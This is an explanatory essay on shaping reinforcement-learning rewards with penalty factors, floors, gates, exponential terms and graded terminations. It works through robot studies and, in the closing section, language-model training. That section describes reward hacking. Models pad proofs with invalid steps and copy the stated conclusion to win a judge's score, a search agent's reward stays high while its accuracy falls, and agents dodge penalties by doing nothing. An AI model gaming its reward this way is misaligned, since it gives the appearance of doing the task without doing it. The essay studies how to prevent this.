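Suppose two trips break a rule after covering 0.4 and 0.6 of the route. Under a gate both score 0, and the robot learns nothing from them because the scores are equal. With a floor of 0.01 they score 0.004 and 0.006. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so GRPO computes advantages of −1 and +1, the same as it would for 0.4 and 0.6. The floor can be very low because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

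This changes when a third trip obeys the rule. Suppose it covers half the route and scores 0.5:

| Floor | Advantage, violation at 0.4 | Advantage, violation at 0.6 | Advantage, obedient trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gate) | −0.707 | −0.707 | +1.414 |
| 0.01 | −0.711 | −0.703 | +1.414 |
| 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.66 | +1.41 |
| 0.5 | −1.07 | −0.27 | +1.34 |

With a floor of 0.01, the obedient trip determines the standard deviation, and the two violating trips get almost the same advantage. Designers usually want this, because the robot learns to make progress while every trip breaks the rule, then learns mainly to obey once some trips obey it. A floor of 0.5 still rewards progress on the violating trips, which helps if obedient trips are rare.

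Algorithms that normalise over a whole batch, instead of over attempts at the same task, behave like the second case as soon as any attempt in the batch obeys the constraint. A low floor then helps little on a task where every attempt still breaks it.

The small constant that many versions of GRPO add to the standard deviation sets a lower limit on useful floors. If s is the standard deviation of progress among the violating attempts, ε the floor and δ the constant, two such attempts get advantages of

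$$\pm\,\frac{\varepsilon s}{\varepsilon s + \delta}$$

In the example, s is 0.1. With δ = 0.0001, a floor of 0.01 gives ±0.91, a floor of 0.001 gives ±0.5, and a floor of 0.0001 gives only ±0.09. The floor therefore has to be well above δ/s, which is 0.001 here.

If the advantages in the example are not divided by the standard deviation, they are −0.001 and +0.001, a hundredth of what they would be without the penalty. Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a language model's gradient must be small if the reward hardly varies between the model's answers.

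### A minimum score is a different thing

A floor under the factor preserves differences in progress, but giving every violation the same minimum score removes them. If both violating trips score 0.01 instead of 0, their advantages are still zero.

The official reward examples for DeepRacer, a model race car that learns to drive itself, use both penalty factors and a floor. In the first example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the car earns 1 point a step near the centre line, 0.5 or 0.1 farther out, and 0.001 once it is more than half the track's width away. According to a comment in a later example, the reward starts at a small number because zero means that the car has crashed or left the track. The small number is a labelling convention and gives a lost car no more guidance than zero would, because the car earns 0.001 whichever way it is heading.

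Another of the examples has a true penalty factor, which multiplies the step's reward by 0.8 if the car steers by more than 15 degrees. A car in the outer band, where a step earns 0.1, loses only 0.02 by steering hard for one step. If that brings it to the middle band, it earns 0.4 more on each step it spends there. The factor discourages zigzagging but still lets the car correct a real error.

The last example adds its terms, giving up to 1 point for staying on the track and up to 4 for keeping clear of obstacles. A car that has left the track with no obstacle nearby earns 4.002 points out of a possible 5.001. If AWS multiplied the two terms, the same car would earn a thousandth of the maximum.

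### The price of a floor

With a floor of ε, an agent gains by breaking the rule when

$$\varepsilon\, r_{\text{break}} > r_{\text{obey}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{r_{\text{break}}}{r_{\text{obey}}} > \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A floor of 0.5 fails if a violation more than doubles the unpenalized task reward, and a floor of 0.01 fails if a violation multiplies that reward by more than 100.

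The break-even point for a factor is the ratio of the reward for obeying to the reward for violating, whereas for an additive penalty it is the difference between them, so the factor can stay the same when the designer doubles all the task rewards. A factor works less well when obeying earns very little. On the crowded pavement, the robot earned 0.6 points a step within the speed limit and 1 above it, so any factor below 0.6 makes speeding earn less than obeying on that step. If a crowd reduces the reward for obeying to 0.005 points a step while speeding would still earn 1 before the penalty, even a factor of 0.01 leaves speeding twice as rewarding.

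When obeying a rule earns nothing, violating it scores higher at any positive floor. In the example at the start of this section, all three trips with a strike scored higher than staying at the depot. This is tolerable for a speed limit but wrong for a rule against striking people, where the designer has to treat the floored penalty factor as a temporary aid to learning or use another form of rule.

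The size of the penalty also depends on what the factor multiplies. A factor on a single step can remove at most that step's reward. Even with a gate on one step, the robot loses at most 1 point, so it will still speed across a road to gain 6 points before the light changes. A factor of 0.5 on the whole trip's reward would remove up to 50 points.

A factor that multiplies the reward for the whole trip has the same weakness as termination, because the less likely a strike is, the less the penalty lowers the average score. Even a gate, which cuts the trip's reward to zero after a strike, lowers the average score by only 1% if the risk of a strike is 1%. On a 100-point trip that is 1 point, so the robot will still squeeze past a pedestrian to save 2 points.

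### When a larger reward outbids the factor

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, works out when a reward is large enough to override a multiplicative gate. Balogh's "gate" can take any value g above 0 and up to 1, so it is a penalty factor in the terms used here. Balogh studies how to train an agent to put people's needs before its own reward in a small simulated world. At each step when nobody is waiting, there is a 0.5 probability that one of two people asks for water, and the agent then has two steps to bring it. Bringing water earns R = 3 points, and the agent's own task earns r_o points a step. Missing the deadline counts as harm.

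The factor g multiplies the *whole value* of the harmful action, including everything the agent expects to earn afterwards. With one step left before the deadline, the agent compares

$$\text{serve: } R + \gamma V_0 \qquad\qquad \text{ignore: } g\,(r_o + \gamma V_0)$$

where V₀ is the value of continuing when nobody is waiting, and γ is 0.95. If ignoring the request also brings a one-off bonus J, the agent ignores it when

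$$J > J^{*} = \frac{R + (1-g)\,\gamma V_0}{g} - r_o$$

This is the 1/ε rule with future rewards included, since J exceeds J* exactly when the total value of ignoring is more than 1/g times the value of serving. A smaller factor g increases the bonus needed for this, but the bonus stays finite. With r_o = 1, serving is worth about 34 points, so a bonus of 36 is enough at g = 0.5, 3,391 at g = 0.01, and about 34 million at g = 0.000001.

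Raising the agent's ordinary reward r_o for good has a different effect. However high r_o becomes, it outbids the factor only if

$$g > \frac{\gamma k}{1+\gamma k} \approx 0.936$$

Here k, about 15.3, is the value of continuing per point of r_o when r_o is large. A higher r_o increases the reward the agent gives up by serving, because serving takes up a step of its own task, but it also increases the future reward that the factor would shrink. Counting the present step, the factor would apply to reward worth about 15.5 steps of the agent's own task, so if it removes more than about a fifteenth of the total, the agent loses more than the one step it saves by not serving.

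This protection assumes that the factor scales future rewards as well as the current one. If it scaled only the current step's reward, V₀ would cancel and the agent would ignore the request whenever r_o exceeded R/g, which is 6 points at g = 0.5. Many robot rewards apply their factors to each step separately, so the figure of 0.936 does not hold for them. The figure also depends on the discount factor and on how often people ask for water.

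Balogh also proves that, in a single decision, no fixed positive factor or fixed finite penalty can rule out a forbidden action whose value can be arbitrarily large. If all values lie between −M and M, an additive penalty above 2M is enough. By the same reasoning, a factor below m/M is enough if obeying is always worth at least a positive amount m and violating is worth at most M. When m is zero, no positive factor works.

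Balogh's own solution is a veto that removes forbidden actions from the agent's options when it acts. The paper also gives a function that ranks every permitted action above every forbidden one without a veto. It squeezes all values into the range from 0 to 1 and adds 1 to the permitted ones. A designer could score training trips the same way. The two violating trips would score 0.4 and 0.6, and the obedient one 1.5, so the scores would still distinguish between violations while keeping them all below obedience. But a robot that stayed at the depot would score 1, which is also higher than any violating trip, and this brings back the inaction trap. Any score that places all obedient attempts above all violations has this effect, because doing nothing is usually obedient.

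### Products that vanish

The product of several factors can be close to zero even when each factor is well above it. Ten factors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. If each of ten factors has a floor of 0.01, the product can fall to 10⁻²⁰, far below the small constant in GRPO's denominator. The designer therefore has to set a floor on the product itself or choose the individual floors based on the number of factors. For a combined floor of 0.01, ten factors each need a floor of about 0.63.

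When ten penalty factors are each 0.5, a change in task progress affects the score about a thousandth as much as it would without penalties. Fully correcting one violation doubles the score, but only from about 0.001 to 0.002. Normalising scores within the group amplifies that difference if the other attempts score equally low, but if one of them scores 0.5, the improvement barely changes the normalised score.

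*SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, keeps the product of its penalty factors above zero. It labels four kinds of low-value reasoning step and gives each kind a factor of 1 − λr, where r is the fraction of steps with that label and λ is below 1, so no single kind can reduce the reward to zero. If λ were 0.9 for all four, each factor would be at least 0.1. If each step also has only one label, the four fractions add up to at most 1, so the factors cannot all fall to 0.1 together, and their product is also at least 0.1.

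The same decay affects long tasks in which every step has to succeed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers a chain of H steps that each succeed with probability p, so the whole chain succeeds with probability p^H. The slope of this objective with respect to p is p^(H−1) times the slope of an objective that counts successful steps. For 100 steps at 95% each, that factor is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006. The paper proposes a mixture of the two objectives that starts close to the step count and shifts towards the product as p approaches 1, where the product no longer weakens the signal. A designer could introduce penalty factors in the same way, starting them near 1 and lowering them as violations become rarer.

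### Exponential factors and their width

A factor that never reaches zero can take the same exponential form as the lunar robot's reward for low power, with an error e in place of the power:

$$f = e^{-e/\sigma}$$

The *width* σ sets how fast the factor falls with distance. The factor is always positive in theory, but when σ is small it can be too small to use. If a robot's hand is 2.5 metres from its target and σ is 0.025 metres, the factor is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Walking half a metre closer changes the reward by too little to affect training. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds the same effect in a mathematical model of learning to reach a target. In the model, learning converges exponentially fast when the agent already ends up near the target, but is much slower when it ends up far away, where the narrow reward is exponentially small.

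A wide exponential gives a small but usable reward far from the target, though it rewards precision near the target less than a narrow one does. With σ = 0.5 metres, the reward at 2.5 metres is 0.007. Reducing the error from 10 to 2 centimetres raises the reward by only 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the narrow exponential.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore make the width depend on the current error. The last two columns of this table give the position reward that their widths produce at the two ends of each range:

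| Position error | Width σ (m) | Reward at the far end | Reward at the near end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cm or more | 0.5 | 0.007 (at 2.5 m) | 0.22 |
| 50–75 cm | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 25–50 cm | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10–25 cm | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 5–10 cm | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| below 5 cm | 0.025 | 0.14 | 1 |

Within each range the reward rises clearly as the hand approaches the target, but it drops at each boundary. A hand 10 centimetres away earns 0.51, and one slightly closer earns 0.14. The reward does not exceed 0.51 again until the hand is within 1.7 centimetres, so a robot that cannot be that precise would earn more by hovering at 10 centimetres. The drops did not keep the trained robot at that distance, since its average error was 3.2 centimetres.

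Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and suggest a width that varies continuously. For the reward to rise all the way to the target, the width must also shrink more slowly than the error. If it shrank in proportion to the error, e/σ would be constant and so would the reward. Adding a wide and a narrow exponential also avoids the drops, because both terms rise as the error falls.

Adaptive widths do not fully solve the problem of distant targets for this robot, because its task reward multiplies the position reward by the orientation reward and by a third reward for bringing the body close to the target. If both the hand and the body are 2.5 metres away, the third reward is about 0.012. Even with perfect orientation and a weight of 5, the task reward is then about 0.0004, while the rewards for stability, low power and smooth movement can add up to 1.55. By the product rule,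 small values of the other factors also shrink the effect of the reward for the body's position. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue instead that this reward guides the robot at this distance because the other factors are small. The robot more likely learned to walk to distant targets because training began with targets close by and gradually moved them away.

### Clipping at zero or multiplying by an exponential

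Many robot rewards start as a sum of task rewards and penalties. Early in training, the penalties can make the total negative, so the robot gains by ending the episode. One remedy is to *clip* the total, replacing every negative value with zero:

$$R = \max(r - x,\; 0)$$

where x is the sum of the penalties. The documentation of LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*, the settings file of a framework for training legged robots, lists an option to use only positive rewards, which is on by default.

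Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot that can walk in many styles. To keep penalties from overwhelming the task reward, they multiplied it by an exponential of the penalties instead:

$$R = r\, e^{-c x}$$

With c = 1 and a task reward of 1, the three forms compare as follows:

| Penalties x | Sum, 1 − x | Clipped sum | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
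| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | −4 | 0 | 0.007 |

For small penalties, all three are nearly the same. Once the penalties exceed the task reward, the clipped sum is always 0. Two steps with task rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and a penalty of 1 both score 0, so the robot has no immediate reason to prefer the one with more progress. It also has no immediate reason to reduce a penalty from 5 to 2. With the exponential factor, the two steps score 0.15 and 0.22, and reducing the penalty from 5 to 2 multiplies the score by 20.

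If a plain floor multiplies the reward by 0.01 for every violation, large or small, the robot still learns to make progress but not to make its violations less serious. The exponential rewards both. But it has no floor, and because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, it can shrink to almost zero as other products do. Margolis and Agrawal use sixteen penalty terms. If each came to 1, the factor would be about 0.0000001 at c = 1, compared with 0.73 at the value they chose, c = 0.02.

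A low c also means that violations reduce the reward less. With c at 0.02, the penalties must reach about 35 to halve the reward. The designer therefore has to choose c based on the penalties an untrained robot incurs, then check that it is still high enough to discourage violations once the robot is trained.

A robot can still learn when the reward is flat on one step, because its action may earn a positive reward later. Learning is most likely to stall when small changes in behaviour cannot take the robot out of the flat region. The defaults in LeggedGym-Ex show how this could happen. The reward for matching a commanded speed is the exponential of minus the squared error divided by 0.25. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 2 metres per second earns about 0.0000001, before weighting. Reaching 0.5 metres per second raises this to about 0.0001. If the penalties for moving are larger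 than that, clipping returns zero in both cases, and the robot gets no credit for starting to walk.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, keep the clipping but reduce the time that robots spend in the flat region. They trained a single policy to control up to 50 different legged robots, multiplying all the penalties by a coefficient that starts at zero and rises as the robots' performance improves. A step with a tracking reward of 1.5 and full penalties of 4 would score 0, but with the penalties at a tenth of full strength it would score 1.1. After clipping, they also add a small bonus for staying alive, so a robot on a clipped step still loses something by falling. The bonus is the same for every step the robot stays up, so it doesn't distinguish better clipped steps from worse ones.

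## Terminations that depend on the size of the violation

A graded termination multiplies the current reward and all later ones by a penalty factor, so even a brief violation can greatly reduce the total reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues based *Constraints as Terminations*, their method for walking robots, on this idea.

### The algorithm

Suppose the delivery robot's limits are 6 km/h and a 10-degree lean, and on one step it travels at 8 km/h and leans by 11 degrees. The algorithm first measures each violation, c⁺, as the amount over the limit, which here is 2 km/h and 1 degree. Because the units differ, it divides each violation by a running estimate of the largest recent violation of the same rule and caps the result at 1. If those estimates are 5 km/h and 2 degrees, the scaled violations are 0.4 and 0.5.

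The algorithm then multiplies each scaled violation by that rule's *ceiling*, the highest termination probability the rule can cause. With a ceiling of 0.25 for both rules, the results are 0.1 and 0.125. The larger one becomes the termination probability δ:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right)$$

Here p_i^max is the ceiling of rule i, and c_i^max is its running maximum. Finally, the algorithm multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ and passes δ to the learner in place of the usual signal, which is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 if not. The target for the value estimate becomes

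$$y = (1-\delta)\,\bigl(r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\bigr)$$

This is the ordinary target when δ = 0. The target is zero when δ = 1, because this method also removes the reward on the violating step.

The algorithm uses the probability that the episode ends directly, instead of drawing a random number to decide, which gives the same result on average. The simulated robot carries on after a violation and can practise recovering from it. Chane-Sane and colleagues needed only a few extra lines of code to add this to Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

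After each batch of experience, the running maximum moves part of the way towards the largest violation in that batch. As the robot improves, the maximum falls and a violation of the same size gives a larger δ, so the rule becomes stricter during training even if the designer changes nothing. In the example, 2 km/h over the limit gives δ = 0.1 when the running maximum is 5 km/h, and 0.25 when it has fallen to 2 km/h.

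The running maximum also affects rules with a ceiling of 1, which are meant to be hard. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues write that any violation of such a rule removes all later reward, but under the formula, a violation half as large as the running maximum gives δ = 0.5. The maximum shrinks with every batch without a violation, so when a rare violation occurs late in training, δ will usually reach 1.

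Taking the largest value instead of the sum lets a designer add rules without retuning the old ones, because sixty small violations together have no more effect than the worst of them alone. The disadvantage is that a robot already breaking one rule badly gets no immediate benefit from correcting a lesser violation. In the example, slowing down to 6 km/h would leave δ at 0.125, because the lean determines it.

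### An extra discount

If δ is 0.2 on five consecutive steps, the agent keeps 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the reward that follows. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earned 1 point a step but stayed at δ = 0.2 forever would have a return of about 4 points instead of 100.

A single violation lowers the agent's expected return by δ times the reward it still expects, including the reward on that step. With 100 points to come, the loss is 5 points for a step at δ = 0.05 and 25 points at δ = 0.25. The agent will still break the rule if doing so gains it more than that. As with any termination, the loss is smaller when less reward remains.

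Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out which constrained problem this kind of discount solves. It limits the probability that the agent's reward stream ends early, averaged over the discounted future. This differs from a budget on total violations. In their version, the chance of continuing after a violation of size c is e^(−λc), so the chance of surviving a whole series of violations depends on their total G:

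$$\Pr(\text{survive}) = e^{-\lambda G}$$

With λ = 0.1, the survival probability is 0.7% at a total cost of 50 and practically zero at 500. An agent that has already reached 50 therefore loses almost no further survival probability by going on to 500. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average survival probability can stay the same while the total cost grows without limit. They recommend the survival form for limits that apply at every moment, such as joint torque, and a cumulative budget for resources the agent uses up, such as fuel.

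### Ceilings and the obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues set different ceilings on the probability of termination for two groups of constraints. The ceiling was 1.0 for collisions of the Solo-12 robot's body or knees and for foot forces above 50 newtons. For all other constraints, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. This avoided the zero scores that resulted when every constraint was hard.

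In simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time with their method and 8% of the time with the competing method, which was their own reproduction of an existing algorithm. The competing method struggled to converge with the full set of rules, so they gave it two of the rules, on the timing and number of foot contacts, as rewards. The comparison therefore shows that their method worked better on this robot, but it doesn't rule out that the competing method could have done well with more tuning.

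They then tested their own method on the real robot, making ten attempts at each obstacle with each of four trained policies. The platform was 24 centimetres high, about the height of the robot's body.

| Success rate | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint | Style rules always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 97.5% | 50% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 85% | 40% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 95% | 30% |
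| Platform | 77.5% | 85% | 17.5% |
| Average | 79.4% | 90.6% | 34.4% |
| *Time over the torque limit* | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The style rules require, for example, a level body. In the first two versions they applied only on flat ground, because a robot has to tilt to climb. Applying them on all terrain reduced success and also increased torque violations, perhaps because a style violation often determined δ, so smaller torque violations did not raise it. *LoComposition* (2026), a later study of energy-efficient walking, notes that the method's public code does not turn the style rules on and off by terrain, so anyone reusing the code has to add this.

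External cameras tracked the robot's position on the course, and the software looked up the height of the ground around the robot. The results therefore show that the policies work on real motors, but they don't show that the robot could have navigated with its own sensors.

### When a violation makes other penalties cheaper

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If a designer includes penalties, the factor 1 − δ shrinks them too. This flaw led Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues to reward low power instead of penalising high power.

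Suppose a step earns 1 point for the task, and the power penalty is 0.4 at moderate power and 0.8 at high power. The alternative is to reward low power, giving 0.6 points at moderate power and 0.2 at high power. The table shows the step's total reward under each form:

| δ | Penalty: moderate power | Penalty: high power | Reward: moderate power | Reward: high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
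| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the robot loses an extra 0.4 points for high power when it obeys the torque limit, 0.2 when δ is 0.5, and nothing when δ is 1. This extra loss shrinks just as much in the reward form, but the remedy does increase the loss for the violation itself. At high power, when δ rises from 0 to 0.5, the robot loses 0.1 points with the penalty and 0.6 with the reward.

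In this example, the reward form is the penalty form plus 1 point a step. Milosevic and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every step's reward is equivalent to rewarding the agent for surviving, so it strengthens all the constraints at once. They use this for a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, whose reward is 1 − f, where f is a bounded measure of effort. Unlike the exponential form, this one does not flatten out at high effort, but the designer has to know the largest value f can take. Their best match to a human gait came after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for an established method that reached similar realism.

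An occasional negative step is harmless if the agent expects enough reward afterwards. If a step scores −0.2 and the rest of the episode is worth 10 points, a violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the agent's expected return by 2.45 points. If the rest is worth −10, the same violation raises it by 2.55. The risk of rewarding violations is therefore greatest early in training, when the robot is still clumsy and can expect mostly penalties.

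Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a version with ordinary penalties for comparison, so we don't know how much the remedy helps in practice. The robot's hand was on average 3.2 centimetres from its target, compared with 4 centimetres in an earlier version of the work (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). But the terrain, the constraints and other parts of the reward also changed between the two versions.

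### What the constraints did for the lunar robot

The lunar study does test what the constraints contribute. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy with all the constraints, one with only the hard ones, and two that each lacked a single soft constraint. They ran 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds each on easy terrain and recorded the percentage of time over each limit:

| Limit | All constraints | Hard only | No body-speed limit | No joint-position limit |
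|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint position | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

Removing one limit greatly increased violations of that limit and barely affected the others, so a designer can add or drop a limit without retuning the rest. The policy with only hard constraints reached its targets about as well, but the reward alone gave it no incentive to stay within the soft limits.

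With all constraints in place, no robot fell, hit the ground with anything but its feet, or exceeded the limit on foot impacts in 5,000 episodes. The simulation kept running after violations, so the lack of failures is not the result of episodes stopping early. It is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 in 10,000 episodes.

On the hardest hills, the robot exceeded the body speed limit 15% of the time, while torque violations remained close to zero. The speed figure is high because the task conflicts with the limit. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs ten seconds to reach the farthest targets, which are 2.5 metres ahead. Arriving sooner gives it more time to collect the reward for holding its hand in place. With a ceiling of 0.25, the robot can gain more reward by speeding than it loses.

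These percentages show how often the robot exceeded a limit, but not by how much. A motor may tolerate many small violations and fail after one large one.

### One rule, two phases

A single running maximum can make a rule almost useless when a task has several phases. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated spacecraft that approaches a tumbling cube, presses a disc against each of two opposite faces, and brings the cube to rest. The spacecraft's body should move at no more than 0.01 metres per second while it holds the cube, but it has to move at about 0.1 metres per second during the approach.

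If the tight limit applied throughout, every approach would exceed it by about 0.09 metres per second, and the running maximum would settle near that value. A drift of 0.01 metres per second over the limit during the capture would then be only 11% of the maximum. With δ capped at 0.25, it would be only about 0.03, too little to deter a movement that could loosen the grip.

Splitting the rule in two fixes this. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and the tight limit applies only while the discs touch the cube. Each limit has its own running maximum, so the approach no longer affects the scale of the tight limit. With a ceiling of 0.5, the same drift now gives a δ of about 0.5. Doubling the ceiling accounts for a factor of two in this increase, and the separate maximum accounts for a factor of about nine.

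The limits on the cube's own motion also apply only during contact. Before contact, the spacecraft cannot slow the cube, so the limits would reduce its reward from the first step whatever it did. However, starting the limits at contact gives the spacecraft an incentive to avoid touching the cube, which the reward for a firm, centred grip has to outweigh.

In 1,000 trials, the policy succeeded 99.5% of the time. It never hit the cube with its body, and it exceeded the contact-force limit on 0.27% of steps. A version with one speed limit that tightened on contact but kept a single running maximum succeeded in only 23.8% of trials. It gripped the cube every time and rarely lost it, but it did not bring everything close enough to rest. The cube was still turning at 0.031 radians per second on average, just over the 0.03 allowed, so many of the failures were probably narrow.

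The spacecraft study attributes this drop to the shared maximum. But this version applies the loose limit during the approach, and a spacecraft moving at 0.1 metres per second exceeds that limit by only 0.02 metres per second. The dilution should therefore be milder than in the calculation above, unless a few much faster spacecraft among the 4,096 in each batch set the maximum. The experiment is stronger evidence for splitting the rule than for the shared maximum as the cause of the drop.

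### When to tighten

Raising a ceiling during training is different from tightening the limit. If the designer gradually lowers the delivery robot's speed limit from 10 to 6 km/h, a robot travelling at 7 km/h is not penalized until the limit drops below 7, and by then it may have learned to rely on that speed. With a fixed limit of 6 and a rising ceiling, it is penalized slightly from the start. However, a falling limit can penalize the worst speeding at full strength from the start, while a low ceiling keeps the penalty small for every violation.

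Tightening the constraints too early makes the agent short-sighted. An untrained agent that breaks some rule on every step counts a reward ten steps away at 60% of its value when δ = 0.05, but at only 6% when δ = 0.25. At the higher setting, it can hardly learn from the later effects of its actions and may settle for very cautious behaviour. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore raised their ceilings gradually, from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first 60% of training.

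Raising the ceiling too late leaves the robot little time to unlearn bad habits. Suppose a habit gains 10 points, the robot has 100 points still to earn, and the violation is large enough to bring the termination probability to its ceiling. The habit raises the robot's expected total until the ceiling passes 0.1. On Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' schedule, the ceiling passes 0.1 after 1,500 of 10,000 training rounds, leaving 8,500 to unlearn the habit. If the ceiling stayed at 0.05 and rose to 0.25 only over the last 1,000 rounds, just 750 would be left.

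A late schedule can still work. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid and the Solo-12 robot to imitate recorded movements and then to reach for points in space. The only constraint was a limit on the force under each foot. The maximum probability of termination was zero at first, so that the robots could learn the movements, and rose to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.2 for Solo-12 towards the end of training. In all six comparisons, the constraint cut the time over the force limit by a factor of at least four. With the standard imitation method, for example, the humanoid's time over the limit fell from 0.72% to 0.02%. Accuracy improved in some cases and worsened in others. On the real Solo-12, a policy trained without the constraint jumped as it reached its target, and such movements sometimes made the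 robot shut down.

However, even the policies trained without the constraint exceeded the force limit less than 2% of the time, so the late ceiling had little to correct. The lunar robot trained without soft constraints was outside its joint-position limit 39% of the time, and keeping it within the limit would have meant changing how it walked. None of these studies compared early and late schedules on the same task. A designer can avoid fixing the timing in advance by tying the ceiling to the robot's performance, as Bohlinger and Peters do with their penalty coefficient. However, a robot that never performs well enough would then never face the full constraint.

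## Penalties and gates in training language models

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the whole answer is an episode, which ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a token limit. For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and the model usually gets a single score for the whole episode.

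Designers add several kinds of rules to the reward. A *correctness gate* cancels all credit for good reasoning if the final answer is wrong. A format rule penalises answers that the checker cannot read, or gives them no credit. Length penalties discourage long answers, and the token limit cuts them off. If the model can run commands or fill in web forms, the designer can also subtract points for a forbidden step.

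### The case for a hard gate

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested what happens when wrong answers can earn credit for their reasoning. They collected 151 competition problems, each with three linked questions, and trained models to answer the third, which usually asks for a proof. The training prompts included solutions to the first two questions as hints, but the test prompts did not. A second language model judged whether each proof was correct and gave its reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. The reward was

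$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if the proof is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A correct proof therefore scores between 0.7 and 1. The gate is there because the question already states the conclusion, so a model can pad a proof with invalid steps and then copy the conclusion. The judge may still give such a proof a good score because it reads well.

The experiments compared this hard gate with a soft gate, under which wrong proofs can still earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the hints were expert solutions.

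| Gate | Accuracy | Average reasoning score | Wrong answers with p of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.13% | 3.21 | 34.2% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| Hard | 45.65% | 3.89 | 0% |

Tu and colleagues use the last column to measure *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task. The measure is rough because the judge may give a wrong proof up to 3 points, so an honest attempt with one mistake can count as hacking.

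The accuracy gaps are small. With 46 test problems, the percentages correspond to 18, 19 and 21 correct proofs, and three training runs with the hard gate produced 20, 21 and 22. Tu and colleagues also tried the hard gate with eight other settings of the constants 0.6 and 4, and accuracy ranged from 39.37% to 42.75%. The soft gate's result falls within that range, so a small change to the constants mattered about as much as the gate.

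Tu and colleagues sampled only two answers per problem, so group normalisation gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the difference in score. If one proof is correct, it scores higher with or without the gate, because a wrong proof could earn at most 0.3 under a plain sum with the same weights. Compared with the plain sum, the gate therefore changes the update only when both proofs are wrong. Without it, the wrong proof that the judge likes better gets an advantage of +1. The untrained model solved about 18% of the problems without hints, and at that rate both proofs are wrong about two thirds of the time.

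### Gates while success is rare

A hard gate leaves a model almost nothing to learn from if almost every attempt fails. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, makes this argument for agents that fill in web forms. An agent that earns points for each field may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. But if those points count only after a successful submission, an agent that has never submitted a form successfully gets no credit for anything it did right.

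Verma recommends a hard gate only once the model succeeds some of the time, and proposes dividing the reward into parts:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{safety}} - R_{\text{loop}} + g\,\bigl(R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{path}}\bigr)$$

The terms before g count on every attempt, including the penalty for repeating an action in a loop. The gate g opens on success or on progress that a program can verify, such as a field containing the correct value. It can be graded at first and become all-or-nothing later. With this design, scores still differ somewhat when every attempt fails, but the differences may favor the wrong behavior. An agent can avoid the penalties for loops and invalid actions by doing nothing, so these penalties can lead it into the inaction trap.

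Verma's experimental evidence for gating comes from a search agent. Its reward summed F1 (the word overlap between its answer and the correct one), points for using the passages it found, and penalties for wasteful searches. The training score held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied all the extra terms by a smooth gate, F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. According to Verma, this stopped the reward hacking without stalling training, because partly correct answers still received a fraction of the extra terms.

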